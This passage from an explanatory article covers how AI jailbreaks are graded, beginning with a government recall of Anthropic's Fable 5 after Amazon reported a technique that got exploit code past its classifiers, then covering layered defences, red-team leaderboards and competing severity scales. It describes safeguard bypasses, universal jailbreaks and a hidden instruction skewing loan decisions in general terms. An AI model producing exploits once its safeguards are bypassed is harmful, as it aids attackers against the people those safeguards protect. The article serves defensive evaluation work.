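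Neither the government's evidence nor the Amazon report appears to be public, so outsiders have to rely mostly on Anthropic and the people it showed the report to. One of them is Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security. She says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

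Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that the flaws were minor and already known. In its tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no company could release a new model.

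The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear whether any were conditions of the models' return.

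### Failed safeguards and capable attackers

People can call a jailbreak serious because a safeguard failed or because of what the attacker gained. These standards can lead to very different judgments, as in the Amazon case. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 lists writing exploits among the activities its classifiers should block, so at least one output got past a safeguard meant to stop it, even though a much smaller model could have produced the same code. Anthropic later said the technique had allowed only routine defensive work, which describes finding the flaws better than it describes demonstrating an exploit.

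Judging a jailbreak by what the attacker gains is more practical than counting every bypass as a failure. Expert testers keep finding jailbreaks in every leading system, so every system would fail the stricter standard, and developers would still not know which jailbreaks to fix first. A jailbreak also makes an attacker no more dangerous if it provides only what a free tool already offers.

The first bypass someone finds may not show how serious the worst one could be. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep users from the underlying model's abilities, so a technique that produces something trivial on one target might produce something dangerous on a harder one. Anthropic's comparison covered the outputs in Amazon's report and could not rule this out. Anthropic does say that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities. It also says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards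 and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but it gives no details of their tests.

Existing scoring methods differ on how much weight to give a jailbreak's consequences. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, scores a technique higher if it works on more models from more companies and if an attacker can easily redirect it to new goals. A technique that made ten models explain something from a school textbook could score well on both counts, even though the attacker would gain almost nothing. Kumari's *Explained* reports that Microsoft judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique alone.

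Gain is probably the better measure of how dangerous a particular jailbreak is. The failure rate is more useful for judging how far to trust a safeguard, and a government deciding whether a model should stay in service needs to know both.

### The case for layered defence

Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak for Fable 5, even a universal one, and it relied on several layers of defence to limit the damage. It trained the model to refuse, screened exchanges with classifiers and analysed records for patterns of misuse. It aimed to ensure that jailbreaks were either narrow or took a lot of resources to develop, and to shut down successful ones quickly.

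Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 because of the last layer. It says the policy harms its relations with customers but lets it study jailbreaks and respond to them. Retention is most useful against someone who needs the model's help for days or weeks.

The layers, like Anthropic's probe and classifier, help most if they make different mistakes. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same disguised attacks, one in ten does.

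OpenAI makes a similar argument for GPT-5.6, saying that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers throughout the chain. This is a good reason to worry less about a narrow jailbreak, but it is much less reassuring about a universal one, because the method that gets past one barrier may also get past the next.

Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports, based on OpenAI's system card, that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 Sol's launch and that OpenAI says it mitigated the ones reported.

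FAR.AI, by contrast, found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. The results are compatible because FAR.AI was testing resistance to basic attacks. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it tested each model against 1,000 random combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques and 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding none in this test is good evidence that copying known methods will not be enough to jailbreak a model universally, but it is little evidence of what specialists can do with new methods.

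The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5. The statement followed thousands of hours of testing, a much more demanding search than FAR.AI's, but it covers only the people who had tried to find one.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos models in cyber defence. Graders score four factors:

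| Factor | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | What a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | One software flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
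| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work | Already public |

Capability gain depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows about cyberattacks, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, the capability gain is lower because an expert still has to work out which three.

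Graders add the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 (informational) through 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each extra point multiplies the risk by some factor $b$, adding the scores is the same as multiplying four separate contributions:

$$b^{\,g+r+w+d} = b^{g}\times b^{r}\times b^{w}\times b^{d}$$

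Here $g$, $r$, $w$ and $d$ are the scores for capability gain, breadth, weaponisation and discoverability. The formula is only a way to understand the design, since Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" and has not calibrated it against actual harm. Because $b^0 = 1$, a jailbreak with no capability gain could still reach a high total through the other three factors, so the draft ends the scoring at level 0 if the capability gain is zero.

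Graders may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it if they think it understates the danger. For example, one output may be exceptionally dangerous, the weakness may take a long time to fix, or the jailbreak may become worse when combined with others. This rule prevents a developer from arguing for a lower level than the total gives, but the developer could still get a low total by giving the four factors low scores.

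Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had enabled a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the severity high. If a jailbreak gets a present-day model to find it, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak falls to level 0 even though the model's behaviour is the same. The ban on lowering a level doesn't prevent this change, because the later grade is a new assessment against newer tools.

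By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would also be at level 0, because other models could produce every result in the report. That is a reasonable application of the scale if the account is complete. But Anthropic drafted the scale within weeks of a dispute centered on whether other models could produce the same results, so the rating is not independent support for Anthropic's position.

### Cases that strain the scale

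Graders measure capability gain by comparing the jailbroken model with a baseline set of tools. The baseline rises with every release, and it can rise because defenses have improved or because attackers have better tools. Log4Shell, for example, became less useful to attackers partly because defenders learned to detect and fix it. But if someone released an open-weight model that wrote excellent malware, a jailbreak that got the same malware out of Fable 5 would also drop to level 0, even though the world would have become more dangerous.

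Grading a jailbreak by what it adds to the abilities attackers can already get from other models makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix, because blocking a jailbreak that adds nothing would not stop the attacker. It makes less sense for a government trying to track the total danger. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day and someone jailbreaks both. If graders compare each model with the other, neither jailbreak adds anything, so both get level 0, even though attackers now have an ability that nobody had the day before.

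Graders could avoid part of this problem by comparing a jailbroken model only with tools that need no jailbreak. Anthropic said in June that other public models could find the flaws in the Amazon report without a bypass, so its comparison met this stricter standard. The choice of baseline would matter in other cases. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one of Anthropic's comparison models. Counting everything a jailbroken GPT-5.5 can do would raise the baseline considerably. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called this choice an open question.

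Narrow jailbreaks are also hard to grade because attackers can combine them. Suppose an attack has five stages and a separate jailbreak unlocks each one. Each would get a low score for breadth, but an attacker who already has four needs only the fifth to complete the attack, even if it is no more powerful than the others. The draft lets graders raise the level in such a case, but only if they know about the other jailbreaks. Different people may have reported them to different companies, under agreements that restrict what they can share. The attacker may also use a different model for each stage, so no single developer would see the full set.

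The scale works worst for biased output. A user who gets a model to insult a religious group gains almost no capability, because anyone can write an insult. The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks, and extending its first factor to bias would put nearly every case at level 0. In his talk on AISI's work, Davies similarly distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which provide reliable help through many steps, from a single toxic reply.

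Bias mainly harms the people the model describes or judges, so a severity scale would have to count them. If a hidden instruction caused an eight-point gap like the one in the loan example, 10,000 applications from the less favoured group would result in about 800 extra rejections. Severity would depend on the number of decisions, the size of the gap, how much each rejection harms the applicant and how long the attack goes unnoticed. An insult seen only by the person who asked for it would usually score far lower. Microsoft's approach, which judges consequences, can handle both cases more easily than a scale that starts with the attacker's capabilities.

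### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft and compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. The table lists the main differences.

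| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the other three factors | Breadth, ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Highest score for capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| Meaning of that score | Expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts | About as capable as the same kind of model without safeguards |
| Grouping | One total from four factors | Severity (gain and scope) plus likelihood (deployment and discovery) |
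| Effect of capability gain on the result | A score of zero ends the scoring | Acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |

Rating severity and likelihood separately helps a developer choose a response. A severe jailbreak that only a few experts could find may leave time for a careful fix, while a milder one that is spreading online may need a quick filter. A single score combining severity and likelihood could be the same for both.

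The new top score for capability gain also depends on how much a jailbreak impairs the model. Some disguises that got past Anthropic's classifiers made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions. A cyber jailbreak with a similar effect would not earn the top score because the attacker would not get the model's full ability.

To get the Forum's highest score for scope, a jailbreak only has to work, without a redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal only if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A jailbreak that worked in two unrelated categories but failed half the time could therefore get the Forum's highest score for scope without counting as universal in FAR.AI's test.

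Like Anthropic, the Forum uses a baseline that rises as other tools improve, so the same objections apply. It does say that a score of zero is no reason to ignore a jailbreak, and that developers should handle such cases through their normal policies and security ratings. The Forum has invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### Who assigns the score

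Grades on a shared scale are comparable only if everyone applies the scale the same way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's draft but object to developers grading their own failures. Companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so admitting to a severe jailbreak damages their reputation. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the problems.

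Besides published criteria, they want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval and would have to include the decision in published statistics, which would expose persistent undergrading. Techzine raises a broader concern that Anthropic is trying to write the rules for judging the whole industry.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks will never disappear completely, so organisations need a common severity scale to prioritise them consistently. Developers know their own models best and need to help write the criteria, but they have too much at stake to be the only ones rating jailbreaks.

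Outsiders can already measure how often safeguards fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds on tests of chemical and biological misuse, for 54 models in each category. In November 2026, the figure for chemical misuse was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Capability gain is harder for outsiders to grade. To give the Forum's top score, a grader has to know what the model can do without its safeguards, and usually only the developer and a few government or contracted testers can run it without them. An independent grader would need the same access or have to rely on the developer for the most important number on the scale.
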